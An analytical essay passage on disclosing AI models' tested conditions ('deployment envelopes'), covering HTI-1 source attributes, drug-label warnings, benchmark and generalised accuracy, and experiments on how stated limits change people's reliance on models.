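A cheaper requirement could avoid some of this. Under HTI-1, developers had to write down the facts, build a screen for clinicians and keep it up to date. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* is a free template for the 31 attributes, based on a label the institute first published in 2020 for its own sepsis model. If developers only had to fill in such a document and send it to buyers, they would avoid the cost of the screen, and committees would still get the information they need.

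### Moving the blame

Opponents also argue that disclosure helps developers more than patients. Suppose a vendor declares that a model is for adults, and a hospital runs it on a 16-year-old. The vendor can say that it gave a warning, even if the warning was in a long list that no doctor opened, and the hospital can no longer say that it had no way of knowing.

In most US states, a drug company meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, a principle called the *learned intermediary doctrine*. This makes sense when the doctor can act on the warning, and the same condition should apply to a model's declared limits. A hospital can avoid using a model on patients under 18 because it knows their ages. It can do much less with a statement that accuracy may fall "where clinical practice differs from the development sites", because it does not know how those sites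 practised. A fair rule would let a developer rely on a declared limit only if the deployer could reasonably have checked whether it applied.

Removing the requirement does not move the blame back to the developer, though, because hospitals will have the same legal duties and less information with which to meet them. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age and similar characteristics. The attributes covered the use of demographic data, and the California Department of Justice told ONC that finding this out would become much harder without them.

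### Envelopes drawn to suit the seller

A developer worried about lawsuits may draw the envelope very narrowly. It could declare a model valid only for the three teaching hospitals where it was tested, then sell it to 100 others. All 100 would be outside the envelope from the first day, so the developer would have a defence if any of them sued. A developer more worried about sales might declare the model suitable for "a broad range of inpatient settings", which excludes no customer.

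These objections fit poorly with the claim that nobody reads disclosures. If buyers never read the envelope, a developer does not need to keep it vague to make sales. The greater danger is then a narrow envelope, because it loses the developer no sales and still protects it in court. If buyers do read the envelope, a narrow one loses customers, which gives the developer a reason to test more widely.

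Compulsory fields for the test conditions would reduce vagueness but would not stop a developer from declaring too narrow an envelope. Drug regulation deals with both problems by giving the label consequences. A company cannot simply claim a broad use, because the FDA approves the label and wants trial evidence. The company also has a reason not to make the label too narrow, because the law restricts it from promoting the drug for uses the label does not cover. HTI-1 had no equivalent of either control. The restriction on promotion would be easy to copy. A developer that declares a model valid only for adults should not be able to advertise it to children's hospitals.

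### Too many caveats

Even an honest developer can bury the important limit under unimportant ones. Adding a caveat takes almost no effort and might help in a lawsuit, so the list tends to grow. *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling* (Duke, Friedlin and Ryan, 2011) examined more than 5,600 US drug labels and found that they listed about 70 side effects each on average, with one listing 525. A doctor can hardly keep 70 possible effects in mind, and the list does little to show which ones should change a decision.

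The 31 source attributes had a similar problem. The list included both the tool's funding source and its performance, although performance matters far more to a hospital deciding whether to switch on a sepsis alert. Shortening the list would help, but it would omit facts that somebody may need later.

The FDA compromised in 2006 by requiring a summary of no more than half a page at the top of many prescription labels, with the full text below. The same format could work for an accuracy figure. The developer would first report the group or setting in which the model performed worst, then the most important untested conditions, and put everything else below. A regulator would have to set that order, because a developer free to choose would have little reason to start with its worst result.

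### What drug warnings do to prescribing

In *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors*, Dusetzina, Higashi and colleagues (2012) reviewed 49 studies of FDA drug warnings, covering 16 drugs or classes of drug. Some warnings changed prescribing quickly and strongly, but many had a delayed effect or none. Warnings about one specific drug tended to reduce its use the most. When the FDA advised closer monitoring of patients, doctors generally prescribed the drug less, but monitoring increased only modestly and briefly.

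That last finding is a reason to doubt that a declared envelope would encourage local validation. "Test this model on your own patients before use" is also advice to monitor. If hospitals respond to it as doctors did, some will avoid the model and few will test it.

The history of cisapride, a heartburn drug, is even less encouraging. The drug could cause dangerous heart rhythms in people who had certain conditions or took certain other medicines. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the warnings on the label, and doctors were sent letters about them. Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride*, studied users in three groups of patients. The share of users with a reason on the label not to take the drug was 26%, 30% and 60% in the year before the change, and 24%, 28% and 58% in the year after. The stronger warnings made almost no difference, even though they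 were official, specific and about a potentially fatal risk.

Warnings can also have too much effect. From 2003 the FDA warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in children and adolescents. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior after FDA Warnings and Media Coverage*, estimated that use among adolescents was 31% lower in the second year after the warnings than earlier trends predicted. It was also 14.5% lower among adults aged 30 to 64, whom the warnings did not cover. A hospital that reads of a model's poor results in children might likewise stop using it for adults who were benefiting from it. Newspapers covered the antidepressant warnings heavily, so the label alone may not explain the fall. Controlled studies of AI documentation can better separate such causes.

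Most of this research uses insurance and pharmacy records, which show what individual doctors prescribe to individual patients. It is therefore a better guide to how clinicians would treat source attributes than to how a purchasing committee would. A hospital's drug committee can take a medicine off its approved list, or have the ordering software block it for certain patients. These restrictions work even if doctors haven't read the label. The risky prescribing of cisapride continued until the manufacturer withdrew the drug from general sale in the United States in 2000.

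## The case that general-purpose models have no envelope to declare

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no defined list of uses, so some argue that any limits its developer declared would be arbitrary. By contrast, a drug label lists approved uses, and a sepsis model is built for one task.

### Why a boundary would be arbitrary

The first argument is that no list of a language model's input types would be complete. The model accepts any text, so one user can paste in a tenancy agreement and the next a computer program. Engineers can, by contrast, list the roads, weather and speeds that a driverless taxi will meet.

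The developer also doesn't know what its customers do with the model. Epic knew that hospitals would use its sepsis model to look for sepsis, but a company that sells access to a language model may have customers who build products for their own customers, and may never learn what those products do.

Tasks that look alike to people often give different results when models attempt them, which makes it hard for a developer to extrapolate from the tasks it tested. NIST's *New Report* (2026), an overview of statistical methods, includes results for 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The question writers had labelled each question's difficulty, but the labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Perhaps different things are difficult for people and models, or perhaps the labels were unreliable even for people.

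Finally, a benchmark, meaning a set of test tasks with a scoring method, is rarely a random sample of anyone's real workload. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 17.1% used any random sampling to choose their items, 12.3% relied entirely on easily available data, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The choice of items can matter a great deal. For example, examiners who set a maths paper without calculators pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on that paper is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

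A developer that declared its model accurate for "legal and financial documents in English" would have no evidence that accuracy is different outside that category or uniform within it.

The argument is strong, but it counts against the accuracy figure as much as against the envelope. If nobody can say where a score applies, the developer has no grounds for advertising it as a measure of general ability.

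### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

NIST distinguishes two meanings of a single accuracy percentage. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. *Generalised accuracy* is how well it would do across the larger population of similar questions from which the benchmark is drawn.

The two estimates are often about the same, but their margins of error differ. Suppose a model answers 100 questions several times each, and is always right on 80 of them and always wrong on the other 20. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with no uncertainty. As an estimate of generalised accuracy, 80% has a margin of about eight points either way, because another 100 questions might have included more hard ones. Repeating the same questions would not reduce that margin. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalised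 accuracy. In that case, a buyer who cares about new questions would have little reason to prefer the model with the higher score.

NIST leaves the choice of method to the evaluator, but demonstrates one promising approach, a *generalised linear mixed model*. In a simple version, the chance p that a language model answers a question correctly satisfies

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − d,

where a is the language model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. With a = 2, the model has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance on one of difficulty 2. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution and estimates its spread from the results. Averaging p over the benchmark's own questions gives benchmark accuracy, and averaging it over the whole distribution gives generalised accuracy. This often gives narrower margins than a simple average does,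 but it needs more assumptions.

The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged about 83% on both of two tasks, reading small tables and judging whether logical statements were valid. On the tables, the models were more consistent on each question, but their accuracy varied more from one question to the next. The average alone doesn't show this difference, which matters to a deployer because asking several times and taking the most common answer may be able to reduce inconsistency but does little for a question the model nearly always gets wrong.

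Generalised accuracy still needs an envelope, because somebody has to say what "similar questions" means. A developer who describes the population its test questions came from has already written much of one. If the questions did not come from a defined population, the formula still produces a margin of error, but it is unclear which other questions that margin applies to.

### What 49 out of 50 covers

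In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex software with web access, solved 49 of them, or 98%, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

The usual margin-of-error formula works badly this close to 100%. It gives 98% plus or minus 3.9 points, and so an upper limit of almost 102%. Wilson's method avoids this by keeping every possible true accuracy A for which

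|0.98 − A| ≤ 1.96 × √(A(1 − A)/50).

The resulting 95% interval runs from about 90% to 99.6%.

That interval covers further problems of the same kind, gathered in the same way. Chandra and colleagues invited experts they knew to contribute problems related to current research, with answers that were easy to check, hard to guess and not available in the literature. Many contributors changed the parameters in a calculation from one of their own recent papers. Chandra and colleagues advised contributors to publish any important result instead of submitting it, so the set contains no major open problems. The interval therefore does not cover open problems, questions without a checkable answer, or deciding what is worth calculating.

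Even within theoretical physics, the figure is much less certain for a single field. Only two of the 50 problems are in particle physics, and Astra solved both, which gives an interval of 34% to 100% for that field.

The same model did far worse on another physics test, *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), which has 56 tasks built from the research of 42 physicists. The agent gets a short brief, like one from a supervisor, and has to plan the project, carry it out and write a paper. Astra, again in Codex at its highest effort setting, passed 23.2% of 168 attempts. The grading was stricter, because a pass required both correct numerical results and a paper that met essential standards. But the numerical results were correct in only 39.3% of attempts, so the paper requirement explains only part of the gap.

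The two tests would look alike to a buyer who knew only that both involved physics research, but less so to physicists. Chandra and colleagues warned that a model that excels at well-posed problems may not excel at research, so they would have expected a lower score on whole projects. But nobody could have predicted from the 98% how much lower it would be. The ranking of models changed too. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 problems, fewer than Astra, but did better than Astra on the research projects, passing 27.4% of attempts. The gap between the two models on each test is too small to be sure which is better.

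Experts who examined Astra's failed attempts at the research projects seldom blamed a lack of physics knowledge. You et al. report that 48% of the failed attempts involved reasoning that was not rigorous enough, such as checking a result with a method that depended on the same wrong assumption. A developer who defined the envelope by subject would miss this weakness, because it depends more on the kind of work than on the branch of physics.

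### Rewording the question

Accuracy can also vary within a single task, because people word the same request differently. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available models on reworded benchmark problems. One language model reworded 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, and a second discarded any rewording that changed the correct answer.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording. It solved 38.2% of the problems under every wording and 99.2% under at least one. Across all models and benchmarks tested, the average gap between these worst-case and best-case figures was 74.7 percentage points.

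The worst-case figure is harsh because a single wrong answer counted the whole problem as failed, and each problem had about 20 rewordings on average. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right on each of 21 wordings would get all 21 right only 34% of the time. Phi-4's 38% therefore understates the accuracy an ordinary user would see when asking each question once.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what users would see. It tested 13 models on four benchmarks and found that paraphrasing the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than about five points. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 94.0% to 89.7% on GSM8K. Individual answers were much less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all the wordings. An insurer processing thousands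 of claims would see roughly the stated accuracy, but a customer's wording could decide whether the model got that customer's claim right.

Stronger models may be less sensitive to rewording. In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) tested 34 models on reworded maths problems. The smaller models' accuracy fell by 9–11%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed comparatively stable. Thakur and colleagues concluded that the best models lose the most from rewording. But a model that starts at 93% has more correct answers to lose than one that starts at 48%, and the largest model in their study had only 34 billion parameters.

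All three experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. They still give developers good reason to report the exact prompts behind a score, and preferably the average score over several wordings.

### What a benchmark's name covers

A developer could instead define the envelope by ability, such as accuracy at "reasoning". That would depend on *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with evidence of validity, and 16.0% with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. The review covered papers from leading conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out many of the tests AI companies design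 for themselves.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked whether tests with the same label rank models similarly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that had technical problems or no longer separated the models, and compared the rankings from the rest. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not.

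Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Some safety tests may also measure something other than their stated subject. BBQ is a test of social bias, but models' accuracy on it tracked their results on reasoning tests more closely than on other bias tests. One of its questions describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might name the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

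These results may arise because a model with high general ability does well on almost everything, which would make separate abilities look like one. Desai and colleagues did not correct for this. Rankings also show only which model did better, so they do not show whether 90% accuracy on one test would carry over to another. Still, the results are enough to make "accurate at reasoning" a poor description of where an accuracy figure applies. A deployer would learn more from a few sample questions, the answer format and the scoring rule.

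### An envelope for each task

The most direct reply is that a declared envelope would apply to each accuracy figure rather than to the whole model. GPT-6 Astra has no overall accuracy, but it has a measured accuracy on theoretical physics calculations and another on physics research projects. Its developer could declare an envelope for each figure without listing everything else the model might do, which largely answers the objections about open-ended inputs and unknown uses.

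Deployers can do the same for their own tasks, and they know their inputs better than the developer does. NIST (2026), announcing the TEVV-Athlon evaluation framework, observes that requirements and methods vary greatly between fields and that many parts of an evaluation have to suit the application.

An insurer that uses a language model to sort letters, for example, could test it on a random sample of last month's post. This answers the sampling objection because the test questions come from the real workload. If accuracy is around 80%, about 250 letters are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points. But an organisation with 200 tasks would have to label about 50,000 examples to test them all to that precision, so it would probably test only the tasks where mistakes are expensive.

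Unpredictable performance is a harder problem, because people cannot reliably judge in advance whether a task is narrow enough for one figure to describe all of it. "Sorting letters" may turn out to be two tasks if the model does well on typed letters and badly on scanned handwriting. The insurer would find this out only by measuring accuracy separately for each kind of letter, which requires enough letters of each.

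### Operational design domains for general AI

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, proposed extending the operational design domain (ODD) from driving systems to AI in general. Khlaaf accepts much of the argument against an envelope, agreeing that a general-purpose model has so many applications that nobody can evaluate its risks as a whole. Khlaaf concludes that whoever wants to use the model should name an application, and that each intended use needs its own risk assessment.

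By comparison, aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf thinks insisting on first evaluating a general-purpose model for every conceivable task would be unproductive.

Khlaaf's version of the ODD has five categories:

- the application, such as law, finance or human health
- the people involved, including users, the people a model makes decisions about, and any human who supervises it
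- the parts of the system through which harm could arise, from training data to the user interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and language
- the organisation's assets, such as its data and computing equipment.

With this approach, the developer doesn't have to foresee every use, because a use is outside the domain until someone has named and assessed it. The approach also narrows the inputs, since a tool for summarising medical notes will receive mostly medical notes.

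The categories are less helpful for predicting accuracy, because Khlaaf designed them for finding hazards. One of the 17 sample applications is "Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics", which would include both the physics problems on which Astra scored 98% and the projects on which it scored 23%. Khlaaf encourages organisations to add finer categories, but they would need test results to know where to divide them. The proposal also does not answer the sampling objection unless the assessor tests the model on data from the named use.

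The aviation comparison is weaker on incentives, because an aircraft maker cannot sell a plane without certification. A developer that declared three approved uses for its language model might lose customers to a rival that declared none. It is therefore easier to ask for a per-use domain from a company that builds a medical or legal product on top of a model, because that company has already chosen a use.

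### Calling everything else untested

A developer could also describe exactly what it tested and label everything else "untested". This answers the charge of arbitrariness, because the boundary records what the developer did. The developer doesn't have to know how customers will use the model or guess which tasks resemble one another. It can also admit that its questions were not a random sample, as long as it does not claim that the result extends to other questions. Part of this is already standard advice. Bean and colleagues ask benchmark creators to specify what they measure and acknowledge what they leave out. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but want more clarity when people treat a good score as evidence of logical reasoning.

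The drawback is that almost every real use would be labeled untested. Taken literally, the label would apply even to a GSM8K problem with one word changed, and a deployer would learn nothing from it about their own work. The statement would be accurate, but it could become more boilerplate.

The distinction between benchmark and generalised accuracy suggests a less extreme rule. If a developer drew its test questions at random from a population it can describe, such as one month of customer requests in English, it can extend the figure to that population and give a margin of error. If it picked the questions by hand, the figure covers only those questions, and any wider claim needs a stated reason.

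Under this rule, the 98% in theoretical physics is Astra's score on 50 particular problems. The interval of 90% to 99.6% requires the further assumption that the problems resemble a random sample of the calculations physicists need. Chandra and colleagues published all 50, so a physicist can compare them with their own work and judge whether that assumption is reasonable. Publication also shortens the test's useful life, because future models may have seen the problems in training.

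## Experiments on whether stating limits changes trust

Publishing a model's test conditions, or labelling everything else "untested", helps only if it changes how people use the model. Researchers have measured how people, mostly members of the public, respond to accuracy figures, briefings about a system's limits and warnings about particular cases. Some of the results look better than they are, because people came to trust a system more without getting better at judging when to trust it.

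### The level of trust and its calibration

The level of trust is how far people rely on a model overall. Calibration concerns where they rely on it. A simple measure is

calibration gap = reliance inside the envelope − reliance outside it,

where reliance is the share of cases in which a person uses the model's answer instead of their own. The gap is 100 percentage points for someone who always follows the model inside the envelope and never outside it. It is zero for someone who takes no notice of the boundary.

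Suppose half of a user's cases are inside the envelope. The model is right 90% of the time inside and 50% outside, while the user alone is right 70% of the time in both. The table compares two invented disclosures, assuming that the user follows the model on random cases within each half.

| | Reliance inside | Reliance outside | Average reliance | Calibration gap | User's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
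| No disclosure | 60% | 50% | 55% | 10 points | 71% |
| Disclosure A | 80% | 70% | 75% | 10 points | 71% |
| Disclosure B | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40 points | 74% |

Disclosure A might be a page about how carefully the developer tested the model. It reassures people, so they follow the model more often everywhere. Their accuracy rises inside the envelope (from 82% to 86%) and falls outside it (from 60% to 56%), so overall accuracy doesn't change. Disclosure B tells people which cases to avoid, which lowers average trust but raises accuracy. Researchers who measured only users' trust in the model would count A as a success and B as a failure.

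A larger gap in reliance isn't always better. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) define appropriate reliance as relying on a system where it is more accurate than people. If the model in the example were 80% accurate outside the envelope, the user should follow it there too, and the ideal gap would be zero. Users therefore also need some idea of their own accuracy to decide whether to follow the model outside the envelope.

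### How a bare accuracy figure affects reliance

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how people respond to an accuracy percentage given on its own. In the first of three experiments, 1,994 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. For each of 40 events, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then change their own.

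The researchers gave some participants no accuracy figure and told each of the others that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large set of speed daters. Everyone saw the same 40 predictions, because the researchers had built four models that had those accuracies but made the same predictions for these events. Halfway through, participants learned their own score and the model's, which was 16 out of 20, or 80%.

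Yin and colleagues measured how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. Before the halfway feedback, people told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched more often than the rest. Those told 60% or 70% behaved much like those given no figure. The stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching before the feedback and 1.4% after it. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

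A second experiment, with 757 people, varied the accuracy participants observed. After the model got all of the first 20 right, people told the model was 90% accurate still followed it more than people told it was 60% accurate. After it got only 11 right, the researchers detected no difference between the groups. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the model's observed accuracy changed how much people relied on it later, whether the stated figure was 50% or 90%. The stated figure also affected reliance, even after a poor start, perhaps because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%.

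Most of this behaviour is sensible. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so a score of 16 is little reason to discard the stated figure. It would get 11 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 times, so after a score of 11 the stated figure deserves almost no weight.

The experiments partly support the case for an envelope, because they show that people act on a percentage before they have used the model. A figure from the wrong population can therefore mislead them from the first day. Experience can correct the error only if they are told which answers were right. These participants got a scorecard after 20 cases, but a hospital may need months of records to produce one.

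The experiments can't show whether stating a deployment envelope would have helped, because no participant saw one. All the events came from the same speed-dating dataset, so there were no cases inside and outside an envelope to compare.

### Telling people the limits in advance

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018) came closer to testing a declared envelope in *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*. They recruited 56 licensed drivers for a simulator study at the University of Warwick, and 48 finished it. The simulated car drove itself around the campus while the participant sat in the passenger seat holding an emergency-stop button. On each run the car met five hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out or traffic lights in fog. A weak version of the system could handle one of the five and a strong version could handle four.

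Twenty-one participants had the weak system and 12 had the strong one. They completed a first run with no information about the system. Before the second run, a researcher read out a script about what it could and couldn't do and why. For example, the script explained that a cheap camera works poorly in fog or against a bright sky. After each run, participants rated their trust in the system from 0 to 100.

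| | Weak system, before briefing | Weak system, after | Strong system, before briefing | Strong system, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the system | 32 | 65 | 54 | 71 |
| Average needless stops | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Average crashes | 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Khastgir and colleagues found that learning about a system's faults made people trust it more. It also reduced the stronger system's lead in average trust over the weaker one from 22 points to 5, even though the stronger system could handle four times as many of the hazards. They regard this as better calibration, but if trust is supposed to track how capable a system is, it looks more like worse calibration.

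The wording of the question may explain the result. The researchers told participants that trusting a system meant believing that it does "what it says on the box". A weak system meets that definition once its description includes its weaknesses. The ratings may therefore reflect how honest the description seemed, or how predictable the car had become, rather than how well it drove.

Participants' use of the button is more informative. A crash ended the run, so the averages imply that all 21 people with the weak system crashed the first time and eight crashed the second time. They also made more needless stops the second time. After the briefing, they were more willing to overrule the weak system, both when intervention was needed and when it wasn't, even though they reported trusting it more. Some of the extra stops may have occurred because people who avoided crashing had a longer run in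 which to press the button. For the strong system, the changes in stops and crashes were too small to distinguish from chance.

The order of the runs is another weakness. Everybody drove without the briefing first, so practice may have prevented some crashes in the later runs. A control group of 15 did two runs without a briefing, and their trust barely changed. But they switched from one system to the other between runs, and Khastgir and colleagues don't report their crash figures, so the control results cannot rule out an effect of practice on crashes.

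The disclosure was also much better than most people get, because a researcher read it aloud, with pictures, minutes before the participant needed it. Khastgir and colleagues say it is well known that users don't read manuals. They acknowledge that two earlier driving studies had different results, and suggest this was because those studies told drivers where a system's limits lay without explaining how it worked. If so, a list of limits alone would have less effect than a list with reasons, but the Warwick experiment didn't compare the two.

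### Noticing the boundary without being told

Stated limits would matter less if people could tell for themselves when a case was beyond a model's abilities. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, ran three relevant experiments, each with 1,296 online workers. In two, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial or would reoffend within two years. The researchers had trained the models only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the experiment, and used younger defendants as the unfamiliar cases. In the third, participants guessed a person's profession from a short biography, and the unfamiliar cases were biographies of under 281 characters. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases.

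| Accuracy | Familiar: people alone | Familiar: model alone | Unfamiliar: people alone | Unfamiliar: model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

In the two criminal-justice tasks, people agreed with the model about ten percentage points less often on unfamiliar cases. For biographies, they agreed with it more often on unfamiliar cases, usually by no more than two points.

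On the pretrial task, the ten-point gap also appeared among participants who received no help from the model, because their own guesses happened to match the model's more often for older defendants. The gap therefore isn't enough to show good judgement about when to rely on the model. Agreement is a poor measure of reliance, so an experiment on calibration needs either a group that never sees the model's answers or, as in the speed-dating study, a record of what people thought before they saw them.

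Participants were right to follow the model on both short and long biographies, because it still did better than they did on the short ones, though worse than on the long ones. On the pretrial task, the model lost its advantage over people when the defendants were young, so a warning might have been useful there. Liu and colleagues varied how the model's predictions were explained but not whether people knew its limits, so their results don't show what a warning would have done.

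*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) describes a surprising result from *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021), in which people relied more on a model outside its training distribution, where it performed worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that people turned to the model for the biographies because the short texts gave them too little information, and the same explanation may apply here. A case that is unfamiliar to the model may also be hard for its user, who then looks for help when the model is least reliable. This is a good reason to state a limit instead of expecting users to sense it.

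### Warnings about individual cases

Someone who has read a list of limits must still remember it and recognise the cases it covers. With a warning shown beside the case, they don't have to do either. Some of Khastgir and colleagues' participants complained that the car had given them no warnings.

Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tested whether people's trust in a model's result changes when they are told how closely the input resembles the model's training data. They showed 192 online workers simulated results from models that judged skin photographs, breathing sounds and movement readings, all with a stated accuracy of 90%. Some results came with a score from 0 to 100 for this resemblance. Participants said how much they trusted each result and whether they would make a medical decision based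 on it.

High scores raised trust and low scores reduced it, a pattern that widens the calibration gap. Willingness to make a medical decision moved the same way, but less. Participants also learned something about the boundary. When they had to pick the inputs that would get high scores, their choices overlapped fairly well with the right answers. The overlap was greatest for photographs, which are easier to understand than a graph of someone's movements.

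The health decisions were hypothetical. Participants may also have simply followed the score. Park and colleagues suggest attaching random scores to the inputs in a later study, which would show whether people follow a wrong score as readily as a right one.

The scores can be badly wrong. When the researchers tried the skin model on photographs from another medical collection, its accuracy fell from 92% to 74%. They set their two better detectors to accept 95% of familiar images, and at that setting one flagged only 10% of the new collection and the other flagged 26%. The images they missed would have received scores of 90 or more. Both detectors flagged at least 95% of photographs of faces, but a skin clinic is unlikely to submit those by mistake very often. A score like this would protect users from obviously unsuitable images but reassure them about many that are unsuitable in less obvious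 ways.

In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied how people adjust a model's numerical predictions. Suppose a model underestimates the price of ordinary houses by $10,000 and of mansions by $100,000, because its training data included few mansions. An estate agent who knows only that the model guesses low might add $50,000 every time, leaving the houses $40,000 too high and the mansions $50,000 too low. In an online experiment, participants who saw a mixture of typical and unusual cases also made adjustments that were too similar. Their predictions ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind of case.

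A second experiment tested two messages. A warning that a case fell outside the normal range of the training data reduced the average deviation by 35%. An endorsement, which told people that a case was typical, reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%. In a third experiment, the messages also worked with cases only slightly outside the range.

These are the clearest gains in any of the experiments on individual decisions, because the researchers measured how good people's predictions were instead of how they felt about the model. But if the mixed group in the second experiment started as far behind as the one in the first, its deviation even with both messages was still about 24% to 41% larger than that of people who saw only one kind of case.

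Case-by-case warnings also can't replace a general statement. Software can detect that a house is larger than any in the training data. But if a hospital defines sepsis differently from the developer, the difference affects every patient, and no single record would look unusual enough to trigger a warning. The same is true of a decision threshold that suits another hospital, or a change in how common the disease is. Somebody has to state these conditions before the model is used. None of these experiments compared a general statement with individual warnings on the same task, so they can't show how much each would add to the other.

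### Choosing between models

A person choosing a model has to compare several disclosures at once. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, simulated a market where people face this choice. Participants worked through three tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews, for ten rounds. In each round they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons".

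Each system had an accuracy score and a data quality score, which represented how well its accuracy would generalise. The data quality score is the closest thing to a deployment envelope in the experiment. The researchers varied the share of lemons in the market and which scores participants saw. Some participants saw neither score, some saw only accuracy, and a further group, in the market with the most lemons, saw both.

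People who saw no scores delegated too little when low-quality systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing the accuracy score didn't change how often people delegated, but they chose better systems. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of low-quality systems. A survey of average trust would have missed it, because the overall level of trust stayed the same. The benefit shrank when low-quality systems were most common.

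Participants who saw both scores avoided the lemons but still delegated too little. The systems they chose were right 90% of the time, yet participants delegated only about 58% of their decisions and did about 20% worse than if they had always delegated. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may be one reason.

The researchers also found that people given both scores in the market with the most lemons did about as well as people given only accuracy in the market with the fewest. They take this as a reason to make disclosures easy to act on rather than complete. The result could equally support completeness, since the second score may have made up for the many additional lemons. Offering both scores at every level of lemons could have distinguished between these interpretations.

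The participants had an easier job than a real buyer. They were given a single correct figure for the system's ability to generalise and only had to choose a high one. A deployment envelope describes the developer's test conditions, which the buyer has to compare with its own, so two hospitals might read the same envelope and correctly reach opposite decisions.

People may not make that comparison unless prompted. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy and others, who showed people pairs of models for predicting reoffending and asked which they preferred. The models differed in several ways, and participants paid most attention to stated accuracy, the size of the training data and who had made the model. They less often considered how relevant the training data were. If buyers choose the same way, a developer could declare a narrow envelope beside a high accuracy figure and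 lose few sales.

### Model cards and downloads

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of real documentation. It covers Hugging Face as of October 2022, when fewer than half of the site's 74,970 models had a model card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to identify the sections in 32,111 cards.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
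|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Developers usually described how they had built a model but seldom described where it worked. The share of model cards with a limitations or evaluation section was also falling.

Limitations sections don't always state useful limits. Only 30.1% of these sections discussed gaps or biases in the data, and 27.2% discussed weaknesses of the model, such as the longest text it could accept. Others contained disclaimers, such as that the model was "not intended for production", which may protect the developer but give a deployer nothing to compare with its own data. Developers who reported test results tended to give one figure for a whole test set, which hides differences between groups.

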